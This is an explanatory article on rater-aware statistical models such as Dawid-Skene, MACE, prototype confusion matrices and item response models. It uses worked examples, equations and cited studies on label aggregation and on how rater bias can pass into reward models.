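# Rater-aware models: learning rater representations to separate rater bias from item difficulty

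## What a label says about the item and about the rater

A rater-aware model is a statistical model that uses a collection of judgements to estimate both what is true of the items judged and how each rater tends to judge. Raters may be people or AI models, and they label, score or compare items such as comments, images, chatbot answers or pairs of answers. Machine learning depends on such judgements for both training and testing, but raters who see the same item often disagree. The usual response is to take a vote and discard the dissenting judgements. A rater-aware model instead has at least one parameter for each rater, such as an error rate or a degree of strictness, and estimates it together with the labels or qualities of the items. The approach goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene on the error rates of observers.

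### Why two raters differ

Suppose four people judge whether online comments are toxic. None of them has to judge every comment, so the table of their labels has gaps.

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "People like you are vermin." | toxic | toxic | – | toxic |
| 2. "Kick-off is at eight." | not toxic | – | toxic | not toxic |
| 3. "That referee needs glasses." | not toxic | toxic | not toxic | – |
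| 4. "This argument is lazy." | – | toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| 5. A cheerful greeting containing a number that a hate group uses as a code | toxic | not toxic | not toxic | – |
| 6. "Oh, well done, genius." | toxic | toxic | not toxic | not toxic |

Cara's label on comment 2 is a slip, because a kick-off time isn't offensive. Comment 5 is hard. It has a right answer, but a rater has to know the code to find it, and two of the three raters who saw the comment didn't know it. Comment 6 is ambiguous. It could be contempt from a stranger or teasing from a friend, and without the rest of the conversation, Ana's and Dan's labels are both defensible.

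Most models of labelling assume that each item has a latent label, which is unobserved and lies behind its ratings. Rater bias is a consistent tendency to depart from that label in one direction. Ben seems to have one, because he marked four of his five comments toxic, including two that everybody else let pass. Random error, like Cara's slip, has no consistent direction and tends not to recur. Item difficulty is how likely raters in general are to miss the latent label, and ability (many papers write reliability or competence) is how often a rater gives that label on items of a given difficulty. Dan never saw comment 5, so if difficulty were ignored, he would look better than Cara partly because he was spared it. On a graded scale, raters can also differ in severity, which is how low a rater scores compared with others judging the same items. Asked to grade civility from 1 to 5, Ben might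 give a 2 where the others give a 3.

An ambiguous item has more than one defensible label, so raters can disagree about it without being wrong. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) treats a label as an error if it results from a misread instruction or an accident, and as legitimate variation if it results from a valid reading.

Asking the same rater again can help separate these causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with fact-checking. A rater without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, whereas a distracted rater gets the order of the planets right once and wrong the next time. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reports a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that raters contradicted themselves around 25% of the time across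 four language tasks. Yet *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count of only 56 papers that report checking for this, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. Asking again would distinguish Cara's slip from Ben's strictness, but not Ben's strictness from Ana's defensible reading of comment 6, because both disagreements would persist.

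*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) gives evidence on how much disagreement between raters is error. Three raters described what Reddit comments implied, then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments. Before the review, all three had given the same answer on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. They then corrected their mistakes and stopped counting differences between answers they accepted as equally correct (one had recorded bad conduct by President Erdogan, another by his government). This raised agreement to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different but valid readings. However, the sample is small and excludes comments whose toxicity was in dispute. The raters were also judging their own disagreements, which may have made them too willing to accept an answer as valid.

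*VariErr NLI* (2024) supports the same conclusion with a stricter check. Four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs for whether one sentence follows from the other, wrote down their reasons, and later reviewed the pooled labels and reasons. Pairs kept an average of 1.50 different labels when raters reviewed their own work, and 1.28 when their peers reviewed it. So some pairs were ambiguous, but the review also found errors that had looked like legitimate variation.

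Misjudging why raters disagree also harms the raters. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers, when disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or items with too little information.

### What majority vote assumes

A majority vote over the labels in the table above gives sensible results for comments 1 to 4. Comment 5 is labelled not toxic, two to one, because the only rater who recognised the code has the same weight as the others. The vote on comment 6 is tied.

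Majority vote treats all raters as equally good. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, note that studies of annotation have repeatedly shown that they are not. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority is then right 81.6% of the time, less often than the good rater alone. If the rates were known and the two labels were equally common, the best rule would weight each vote by the natural logarithm of the rater's odds of being right. The good rater would get a weight of 2.9 and the others 0.4 each, so she would outvote them both. The rates are usually unknown, but the Dawid-Skene model estimates them without an answer key.

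Majority voting also relies on raters making independent errors. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time if they don't tend to fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, on 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The panel would have been about 94% accurate if the models' errors had been independent. It was 72% accurate, about the same as its best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

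Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $k$ is the number of raters and $\bar{\phi}$ the average correlation between the errors of two raters. With $k = 9$ and $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$ the result is 2.18. The answer key was the majority label of the human raters, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds much the same thing with another panel: ten model judges who agree unanimously supply about 3.5 judges' worth of independent evidence.

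### The general form of a rater-aware model

Write $y_{ij}$ for the label that rater $j$ gave item $i$, $x_i$ for the observable features of the item (its text, for instance), $z_i$ for its latent label and $a_j$ for the rater's parameters. In the general form, which Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario*, set out in slightly different notation, the probability of a label depends on all of these:

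$$p(y_{ij} \mid x_i, z_i, a_j).$$

The probability of a whole table of labels follows by multiplying over the filled cells and summing over the possible latent labels of each item:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \prod_i \sum_{z_i} p(z_i \mid x_i) \prod_{j \in J_i} p(y_{ij} \mid x_i, z_i, a_j),$$

where $J_i$ is the set of raters who judged item $i$. Fitting the model means searching for the parameters that make the observed table most probable. Empty cells simply drop out of the product, so gaps are no obstacle in principle.

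The families of models differ in which parts of the general form they keep.

| Family | What the rating depends on | What represents the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrices | $z_i,\ a_j$ | a table with the probability of each reported label for each latent label |
| Difficulty models | $z_i,\ a_j$ and a difficulty $d_i$ | an ability, set against the difficulty of the item |
| Severity models | a quality $q_i$ minus a severity $s_j$ | the severity |
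| Neural noise layers | $z_i,\ a_j$, with a neural network supplying $p(z_i \mid x_i)$ | a small layer on top of the classifier |
| Rater embeddings | $x_i$ and a vector $e_j$, usually without any $z_i$ | the learned vector |
| Viewpoint factors | a quality $q_i$, plus the match between the item's slant and the rater's | a position on an axis of opinion |
| Rater-aware reward learning | the difference in quality between two answers, and $a_j$ | a bias term, or a separate scoring function |

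A confusion matrix leaves out $x_i$, so it cannot represent that Ana is unusually good at comments with coded language. *Learning from Multiple Annotators by Incorporating Instance Features* (2021) lists among the field's common assumptions that a rater's errors don't depend on the item's features once its latent label is fixed, and argues that real labels violate this. The product over raters also treats their errors as independent of one another once the item and its latent label are fixed, so a model of this form drops the assumption of equal raters but keeps much of the assumption of independence. In Kohli's experiment, the Dawid-Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

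### Three outputs and two aims

According to Paun and colleagues, people want three things from such a model: corrected labels, a profile of each rater's accuracy and biases, and a measure of each item's difficulty. For the toy table, these would include a corrected label for comment 5, an estimate of Ben's strictness and a measure of comment 6's difficulty, though nineteen labels are far too few to support any of them. Real tables are larger and much emptier. Paun and colleagues analysed one from an online game about what phrases in a text refer to. It has 5,892 items, 294 raters and 43,161 labels, so about 2.5% of its cells are filled. Half of the raters judged 13 items or fewer, while the busiest judged 3,395.

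The choice of output depends on the aim. Ben's strictness is a distortion to remove when the aim is to recover one true label per item, but it is what the model needs to learn when the aim is to predict what each rater would say. In the *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) competition, which had the second kind of aim, entrants predicted either the label a particular rater would choose or the whole distribution of labels for an item.

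Instructions can encourage raters to give their own views or to apply a shared standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 60 people were randomly divided into three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Raters agreed with one another 73.9% of the time when asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 72.5% when given only a short definition, and 93.7% when given detailed guidelines. Much of the disagreement therefore came from leaving the standard open. The high agreement under detailed guidelines shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one.

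Which aim is right depends on the task and on why the raters are being asked. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale from counting how often a name occurs in a document, where disagreement is noise, to identifying sexist language, where it carries information about people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. If they stand in for the designers of a system, the designers may overrule them freely. If they supply evidence about a fact, their expertise matters. If they have authority as representatives of the public, a dissenting label is a vote and should not be corrected as a mistake. Confusing these roles is a practical danger because, as *NUTMEG* (2025) warns, models of rater competence treat consensus as correct and so risk discarding the valid labels of minorities.

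Whether disagreement appears to come from the items or the raters depends on how error is defined. Chew and colleagues analysed the 500 sentence pairs of *VariErr NLI* under two definitions. When they treated the consensus label as the truth, error varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds) than between raters (0.30). When they treated each rater's own later verdict as the truth, error varied far more between raters (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four raters are very few for estimating variation between raters, so the reversal is more reliable than the exact figures.

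### How rater bias reaches a trained system

Training adjusts a classifier so that its predictions match the recorded labels as closely as possible. If Ben had judged most of the comments about sport, the classifier would learn to flag complaints about referees, and without rater identities we couldn't tell from the data that the rule was Ben's. Biases that many raters share are worse, because collecting more votes doesn't reduce them. For example, Röttger and colleagues cite findings by Sap and colleagues that non-Black raters are more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

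Language models also learn from pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and records which one is better. A pair can be ambiguous just as a comment can: the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains, these recorded preferences become the targets of a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model,

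$$p(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives a 73% chance that the rater picks $A$. Developers fit the scores to the recorded choices and then tune the language model to produce answers that score highly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), tunes the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In both procedures whatever moved the raters counts as quality.

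In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured how much rater bias a model picks up in training. They ended each answer with a signature and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured names coded as female, choosing them about 73% of the time when the answers were otherwise equal. A small language model signed with such names half of the time before DPO and 96% of the time after it, so training had amplified the bias. With 227 real raters, who tended to choose longer answers, DPO lengthened two models' answers by 96 and 68 tokens (word fragments), from about 300. Some of the extra length may have improved the answers, but the votes do not show how much.

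## Estimating each rater's error rates when the true label is hidden

To correct for a rater's bias, a developer has to measure it, usually without an answer key. The same problem arises in medicine when several clinicians assess one patient, disagree, and cannot look up who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that estimates the clinicians' error rates and the patients' true states together. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, report that the data in that paper came from five anaesthetists who graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. Researchers still use the model, and some now apply it to language models that label data.

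### One table per rater

The model has two sets of parameters. The class prior $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose latent label is $k$. In rater $j$'s confusion matrix, the entry $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that the rater reports label $l$ when the latent label is $k$. Each row corresponds to one latent label and sums to one. A strict rater and a careless rater may make the same number of mistakes, but the strict rater's mistakes fall mostly in the row for harmless items.

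If we knew all these numbers, Bayes' rule would give the probability $q_{ik}$ that item $i$ has latent label $k$:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_{j \in J_i} \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_{j \in J_i} \theta^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}.$$

The numerator is the frequency of label $k$ multiplied by the probability, for each rater who judged the item, of the label they gave if the true label were $k$. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

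With two labels, it's easier to work in odds. Each rating multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by the rater's probability of giving that rating to a toxic comment, divided by their probability of giving it to a harmless one.

Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time on both toxic and harmless comments and says "toxic", while two others are right 55% of the time on both and say "not toxic". The first rating multiplies the odds that the comment is toxic by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Each of the other two multiplies them by 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If toxic and harmless comments are equally common, the final odds are 19 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 12.7, so the comment has about a 0.93 probability of being toxic even though two of the three raters said it was not.

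So far a single accuracy figure per rater would have been enough. The matrix matters when a rater's errors lean one way, as with this one:

| Latent label | Rater reports "toxic" | Rater reports "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| toxic | 95% | 5% |
| not toxic | 50% | 50% |

This rater says "toxic" so often that the label multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by only 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. Their "not toxic" label divides the odds by 10 (0.50/0.05). If one comment in ten is toxic, the rater is right just 54.5% of the time, and a quality filter based on accuracy would probably remove them. The model instead corrects for the rater's bias and keeps the information in their labels, so "not toxic" lowers the probability that a comment is toxic from 10% to about 1%, and "toxic" raises it to 17%.

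The same arithmetic also handles raters who are uninformative or usually wrong. Someone who marks everything toxic has two identical rows, so their rating multiplies the odds by one and has no effect. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as someone who is right 90% of the time, once the model has learned to reverse their answers.

### Fitting the tables without an answer key

Nobody knows the matrices in advance, of course. With the latent labels in hand, we could count each rater's errors, and with the matrices in hand, we could compute the latent labels. Expectation-maximisation (EM) goes back and forth between the two. The expectation step, or E-step, is the formula for $q_{ik}$ above, which uses the current guesses for the prior and the matrices. The maximisation step, or M-step, then re-estimates both from the new probabilities:

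$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{I} \sum_i q_{ik}, \qquad \theta^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I_j} q_{ik}\, \mathbf{1}[y_{ij} = l]}{\sum_{i \in I_j} q_{ik}}.$$

Here $I$ is the number of items, $I_j$ is the set of items that rater $j$ judged, and $\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=l]$ equals one when the rater reported $l$ and zero otherwise. This counts items fractionally, so a comment that is 70% likely to be toxic adds 0.7 to the rater's toxic row and 0.3 to the harmless row. Each round of the two steps raises the probability of the observed labels or leaves it unchanged, and the procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", stops when the increase becomes very small.

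For the six comments that Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan labelled, vote shares can serve as the starting guess. The probability of being toxic is then 1 for comment 1, one-third for each of comments 2 to 5, and one-half for comment 6. These probabilities add up to 2.5 toxic and 2.5 harmless comments among the five Ben labelled. He flagged 2.17 of the toxic ones and 1.83 of the harmless ones, so the M-step estimates that he flags 87% of toxic comments and 73% of harmless ones. A "toxic" vote from him now multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by only 1.2. The next E-step raises the probability that comment 5 (the greeting with the coded number) is toxic from 33% to 42%. The change is in the right direction, but for a rather flimsy reason. Cara voted against Ana on that comment, and her slip over the kick-off time now makes her look no better than chance.

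Dan's estimate is worse. He flagged only comment 1, which counts as wholly toxic, so his estimated false-alarm rate is exactly zero. From then on, the model treats any comment Dan flags as certainly toxic, regardless of how the other raters label it. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible, and that the 1979 paper already contains examples.

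It may seem odd that error rates can come out of such a loop at all. They can because raters' agreement with one another depends on how accurate they are. Take independent raters who are equally accurate on both of two labels. Two raters with accuracies $a$ and $b$ agree with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (2a-1)(2b-1)\right].$$

In the example with one rater at 95% and two at 55%, each weak rater agrees with the strong one 54.5% of the time, and the weak ones agree with each other 50.5% of the time. This gives three equations in three unknown accuracies, and solving them returns 95%, 55% and 55%. However, it would take about 40,000 items for an agreement rate of 50.5% to be two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. Raters who are each right 80% of the time agree 68% of the time, which reaches the same threshold after about 30 items. The model therefore identifies good raters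 easily in a fairly accurate group but with difficulty in a very inaccurate one, where majority voting also does worst.

The equations have a second solution that fits the data equally well, in which the accuracies are 5%, 45% and 45% and every latent label is reversed. Starting EM from the majority vote in effect rules it out by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong. Paun and colleagues instead chose between such reversed solutions using a small sample of known answers, around five items per class. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), in which two language models classified code comments by type of task and type of AI contribution, used 400 human labels to set the starting values for the prior and both matrices. Known answers matter much more when there are only two raters, because a disagreement alone cannot show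 which of them is wrong.

### When each rater has labelled only a little

With $K$ classes, a confusion matrix has $K(K-1)$ free parameters. That is 2 if the classes are toxic and not toxic, 12 for four classes, and 90 for ten. In the four-class phrase game that Paun and colleagues analysed, a typical player supplied only about one label per parameter, and fewer in the rows for rare classes.

The simplest remedy is to add imaginary labels, or pseudocounts, to each row before dividing. By default, Pullin and colleagues' software adds the equivalent of roughly eight labels per row, 60% of them correct. With these added, Dan's false-alarm rate would be 33% instead of zero. This is more sensible, but nearly all of it comes from the pseudocounts. The software can also estimate only how often a rater is right on each class and spread the errors evenly over the other labels. This reduces the numbers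 to estimate from 12 to four, but it assumes that a rater who makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the wrong labels. Pullin and colleagues warn that this option gives biased estimates for very inaccurate raters.

A hierarchical model learns the typical rater from the data. In the version by Paun and colleagues, each entry of a rater's matrix starts as a score drawn from a distribution that all raters share,

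$$\gamma^{(j)}_{kl} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{kl}, \sigma_{kl}^2), \qquad \theta^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{e^{\gamma^{(j)}_{kl}}}{\sum_m e^{\gamma^{(j)}_{km}}},$$

where $\mu_{kl}$ describes the average rater and $\sigma_{kl}$ how much raters vary. The model estimates both along with everything else. A player with 3,000 labels ends up with a matrix close to their own record, whereas a player with ten ends up close to the average. If raters turn out to be much alike, $\sigma_{kl}$ shrinks and everyone moves towards a single matrix. This is called partial pooling.

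MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) saves parameters in a different way. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it for paid online work, where some people pick bad labels in order to earn as much as possible. For every label, the model imagines a hidden coin toss. With probability $c_j$, the rater's credibility, the rater gives the latent label. Otherwise the rater is spamming and picks a label from a personal habit $s_j$ without regard to the item:

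$$p(y_{ij} = l \mid z_i = k) = c_j\,\mathbf{1}[l = k] + (1 - c_j)\, s_{jl}.$$

This takes $K$ numbers per rater, so four in the phrase game instead of 12. Hovy and colleagues found that it matched more complex systems and did well even under adversarial conditions. However, the model can't represent rater errors that depend on the latent label.

Paun and colleagues examined two players of the phrase game under both models. One, a self-confessed spammer, answered "newly mentioned" for almost every phrase. The Dawid-Skene matrix gives that answer a probability of at least 92% in every row, and MACE gives the player zero credibility and a 99% probability of choosing that label when not paying attention. Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide, because "newly mentioned" is the most common class and the median self-confessed spammer was right 55% of the time. The other was an established good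 player who regularly made one kind of mistake. When a phrase described a property, this player called it newly mentioned 21% of the time, which is understandable because a phrase like "a policeman" can either describe someone or introduce them. The player made the reverse mistake only 1% of the time. The confusion matrix captures this asymmetry, but MACE can only represent the player as credible (0.92) and leaning towards "newly mentioned" when not paying attention.

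Paun and colleagues compared six models with majority vote on four datasets. On two of the datasets, nearly every method had the same accuracy (99% on one and 94% on the other), so the choice of model made almost no difference. The accuracies on the remaining two are below. A dash means the phrase game's data were too sparse to fit that model.

| Method | What it estimates for each rater | Does one sentence follow from another? (800 items) | Phrase game (5,892 items) |
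|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | nothing | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| One matrix for all raters | nothing | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Item difficulty only | nothing | 0.89 | – |
| Dawid-Skene | a separate matrix | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MACE | credibility and spamming habit | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | a partly pooled matrix | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Rater ability and item difficulty | a partly pooled matrix, set against difficulty | 0.93 | – |

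The models that tell raters apart performed best on both datasets. Their lead on the sentence pairs was small, and Dawid-Skene's lead over majority vote there was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the phrase game, the benefit was largest for the rarer classes. Averaged over the four classes with equal weight, majority vote found 63% of the cases and Dawid-Skene 87%. Dawid-Skene also ranked the raters far better. Among 19 established good players, its accuracy estimates had a 0.99 correlation with true accuracy, compared with 0.65 for estimates based on majority vote.

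Accuracy doesn't show overfitting very well, so Paun and colleagues also hid a fifth of each rater's labels at a time and measured the probability each model gave them. The score is a log probability, so values nearer zero are better. On the smallest dataset, with 177 items and 34 raters, Dawid-Skene scored −1.19, worse than both a single matrix for all raters (−0.75) and the hierarchical version (−0.63). Partial pooling improved the score from −4.98 to −4.71 on the sentence pairs and barely changed it on the other two datasets.

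The hierarchical model scored only 0.89 at labelling the phrase game, against 0.94 for the plain version. Paun and colleagues attributed the gap to the mix of players. A handful of very good players made most of the judgements, and a large number of much weaker ones made the rest. Because the hierarchical prior has one average, it pulled the estimates for both groups towards a middle value that fitted hardly anyone. The researchers suggested a prior with more than one peak.

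### Shared prototype matrices

A method from 2025 does something close to that. Chen, Feng and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding the Essence*, assume that a few prototype confusion matrices underlie the whole crowd. Their method, PTBCC, gives each rater a set of weights over the prototypes. For each item the rater draws one prototype according to the weights and then labels the item by that prototype's matrix. Averaged over the draw, the probability of a label is

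$$p(y_{ij} = l \mid z_i = k) = \sum_s w_{js}\, V^{(s)}_{kl},$$

where $V^{(s)}$ is prototype $s$ and $w_{js}$ is rater $j$'s weight on it. The recommended number of prototypes is two. With five classes, one of them starts out correct 56% of the time and the other 16% of the time, slightly below chance, and the data then reshape both. Fitting works much like EM, except that the method keeps a distribution over each unknown quantity instead of a single best value (variational inference).

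One test set has 1,000 labels on 100 texts, from 38 raters choosing among five classes of sentiment. Separate matrices for all raters would need 760 numbers, while two prototypes and one free weight per rater need 78. Chen and colleagues also present the mixture as a richer description of a rater than one matrix can give. That seems doubtful, because a fixed blend of two matrices is still one matrix. The gain in accuracy more likely comes from having fewer numbers to estimate. Their test results fit this explanation, since mean accuracy fell from 74.7% with two prototypes to 73.0% with three and 72.1% with seven.

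Chen and colleagues tested 11 methods on 11 public datasets, mostly with four to ten classes, covering images, audio, sentiment and web search. PTBCC had a mean accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 71.8% for the next best method, 70.5% for Dawid-Skene and 69.9% for majority vote. Its biggest improvement, 15%, came on the small sentiment set just described, and it ran in less than a tenth of the time of comparable methods. The starting values they chose were the best of those they tried on the same 11 datasets, so the 74.7% is probably slightly too high. But the worst setting they list with two prototypes still reached 73.6%.

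In these results, the original Dawid-Skene model beat majority vote by only 0.6 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.32$). Three other methods with a matrix for each rater did no better, and two of them scored below majority vote. Only PTBCC beat majority vote at the 1% significance level. On many ordinary datasets, estimating a matrix for each rater gains little over majority vote. It is worthwhile when raters differ a lot and each has labelled many items, as the busy players of the phrase game had.

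*Let the Prototype Guide You*, a 2026 successor, introduces CPBCC, which learns the shared patterns separately for each class and again gives each rater their own weights over them. It is meant for crowds labeling very hard items, where a single matrix per rater can fail on whole classes. Across ten datasets from five domains, CPBCC raised mean accuracy from 68.7% to 74.1%, and the largest gain was 26%.

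### Equal difficulty and independent errors

The Dawid-Skene model makes two simplifications that MACE, the hierarchical version and PTBCC keep. The first is that all items in a class are equally hard for a given rater. When Ana and Ben disagree about the greeting with the hidden code, the model can explain the disagreement only through Ana's and Ben's error rates, because it has no parameter for the greeting's difficulty.

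The second assumption is that raters err independently once the latent label is fixed. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time, but one copies the other. Together their ratings give odds of 4 to 1. The model multiplies them as if they were separate evidence and gets 16 to 1, or 94% confidence when the correct figure is 80%. The 1979 data may have contained a mild case of this. The first anaesthetist graded every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the model counts these as three independent readings, even if the same habit of reading the form influenced all three.

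The damage is visible in the model's confidence, which some systems rely on. For example, the labelling tool in *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) fits confusion matrices by EM and reports the probability of the winning label as its confidence score. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) checked such scores on 39 datasets with human raters. They sorted items by reported confidence and compared it with how often the labels were correct. Dawid-Skene was overconfident, with an average gap of 13.6 percentage points. Majority vote, with the vote share as its confidence, was underconfident, with an average gap of 12.0 points, since a 6–4 vote often deserves more than 60% confidence. The gaps varied a lot between datasets. On the sentence pairs that Paun and colleagues also used, Dawid-Skene's gap was 6.8 points and majority vote's was 16.9.

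Singer and colleagues also prove that the Bayesian calculation is perfectly calibrated when its assumptions hold and it uses the true error rates. The overconfidence must therefore come from badly estimated matrices or failed assumptions, and probably from both. Temperature scaling, a simple fix, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, with $T$ chosen on items whose answers are known. It cut Dawid-Skene's average gap to 5.9 points. Because it doesn't change the ranking of the labels, it improves calibration without correcting any wrong labels.

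Correlated errors can also distort the model's estimates of who is reliable. The model infers accuracy only from agreement, so raters who share a mistake raise one another's estimated reliability, and a careful rater who disagrees with them appears unreliable. The same can happen to a minority with a defensible view of its own. Zhu's *DGN* (2026) addresses the case of poor raters who agree. Instead of using EM, it builds a network whose links record how much raters disagree, and measures each rater's reliability by their position in the whole network. Zhu proves that this measure tracks raters' error rates and tests the method on benchmarks made up of correlated, low-quality raters.

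## Adding item difficulty to the model of the rater

The Dawid-Skene model leaves out item difficulty, a problem exam boards have long dealt with. Two pupils who each answer seven questions out of ten correctly aren't equally able if one of them sat a harder paper. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, therefore gives every pupil an ability and every question a difficulty, and estimates both from the marked answers. Labelling has the same structure, with raters in place of pupils and items in place of questions, except that nobody has the answer key. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to labelling by estimating the correct answers along with the abilities and difficulties.

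### What the item parameters mean

These models all use the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.50, for instance, and 2 becomes 0.88. In the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also known as the Rasch model, the probability that rater $j$ gives item $i$ its latent label depends only on the gap between the rater's ability $a_j$ and the item's difficulty $d_i$:

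$$p(y_{ij} = z_i) = \sigma(a_j - d_i).$$

A rater of ability 2 is right with probability 0.88 on an item of difficulty 0, 0.50 on an item of difficulty 2, and 0.12 on an item of difficulty 4. On the last item, this competent rater does much worse than random guessing between two labels. Real items can have this effect, such as the greeting with the coded number, which misleads people who don't know the code because it looks friendly.

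The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination $\lambda_i$, a positive number that controls how much ability matters on the item:

$$p(y_{ij} = z_i) = \sigma\big(\lambda_i (a_j - d_i)\big).$$

Suppose one rater's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty and another's is one unit below it. With a discrimination of 3, the first rater is right 95% of the time and the second 5%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, and both approach 50% as discrimination approaches zero. Exam designers look for questions with high discrimination, but Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) point out in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that low discrimination is common in ordinary data, because texts and images vary in how clear a signal they carry.

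The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing parameter $g_i$, the chance of hitting on the right label without being able to work it out:

$$p(y_{ij} = z_i) = g_i + (1 - g_i)\,\sigma\big(\lambda_i (a_j - d_i)\big).$$

Without this floor, the chance of a correct label falls towards zero as difficulty grows. A floor of 0.25 suits a question with four options. It raises the chance that the rater of ability 2 labels the item of difficulty 4 correctly from 12% under the Rasch model to 34%.

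The best-known difficulty model for labelling has a different form. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), which multiplies ability by the easiness of the item:

$$p(y_{ij} = z_i) = \sigma(\lambda_i\, a_j).$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the easiness and $1/\lambda_i$ the difficulty. A rater with an ability of zero is guessing, and one with a negative ability tends to give the wrong label. The formula is the 2PL model with every $d_i$ set to zero, so high difficulty in GLAD corresponds to low discrimination in test theory. As an item gets harder, the accuracy of a rater with positive ability falls towards one half but never below it.

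| Model | Settings for the three items | Easy item | Harder item | Hardest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch (1PL) | difficulty 0, 2, 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2PL | the same, with discrimination 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3PL | difficulty 0, 2, 4, discrimination 1, guessing 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| GLAD | easiness 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

*Probability that a rater of ability 2 gives the latent label.*

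The choice of form can change which label wins. Suppose that toxic and harmless comments are equally common. Let $S$ be the total ability of the raters who voted "toxic" minus the total ability of those who voted "not toxic". The logarithm of the odds that the comment is toxic is then

$$\text{Rasch: } S + d_i\,(n_{\text{not toxic}} - n_{\text{toxic}}), \qquad \text{GLAD: } \lambda_i\, S,$$

where $n$ counts the votes for each label. Say that Ana, who flagged the coded greeting, has an ability of 2, and that Ben and Cara, who let it pass, have abilities of 1 and 1.5. Then $S$ is −0.5. GLAD favours "not toxic" whatever the difficulty, since $\lambda_i$ can only bring the odds closer to even or push them further away. The Rasch model gives a 38% probability of "toxic" if the difficulty is 0 and 82% if it is 2, because at that difficulty Ben and Cara are more likely to be wrong than right.

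So the Rasch model can favor an able minority's label by treating the item as deceptive, whereas GLAD can favor it only if the minority's abilities add up to more than the majority's. But the Rasch model has to estimate difficulty from the same few votes, and a unanimous vote of "not toxic" fits a very deceptive toxic comment about as well as an easy harmless one. The model needs a prior (a starting assumption about which values are plausible) to make the second explanation more probable.

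### Fitting the model without an answer key

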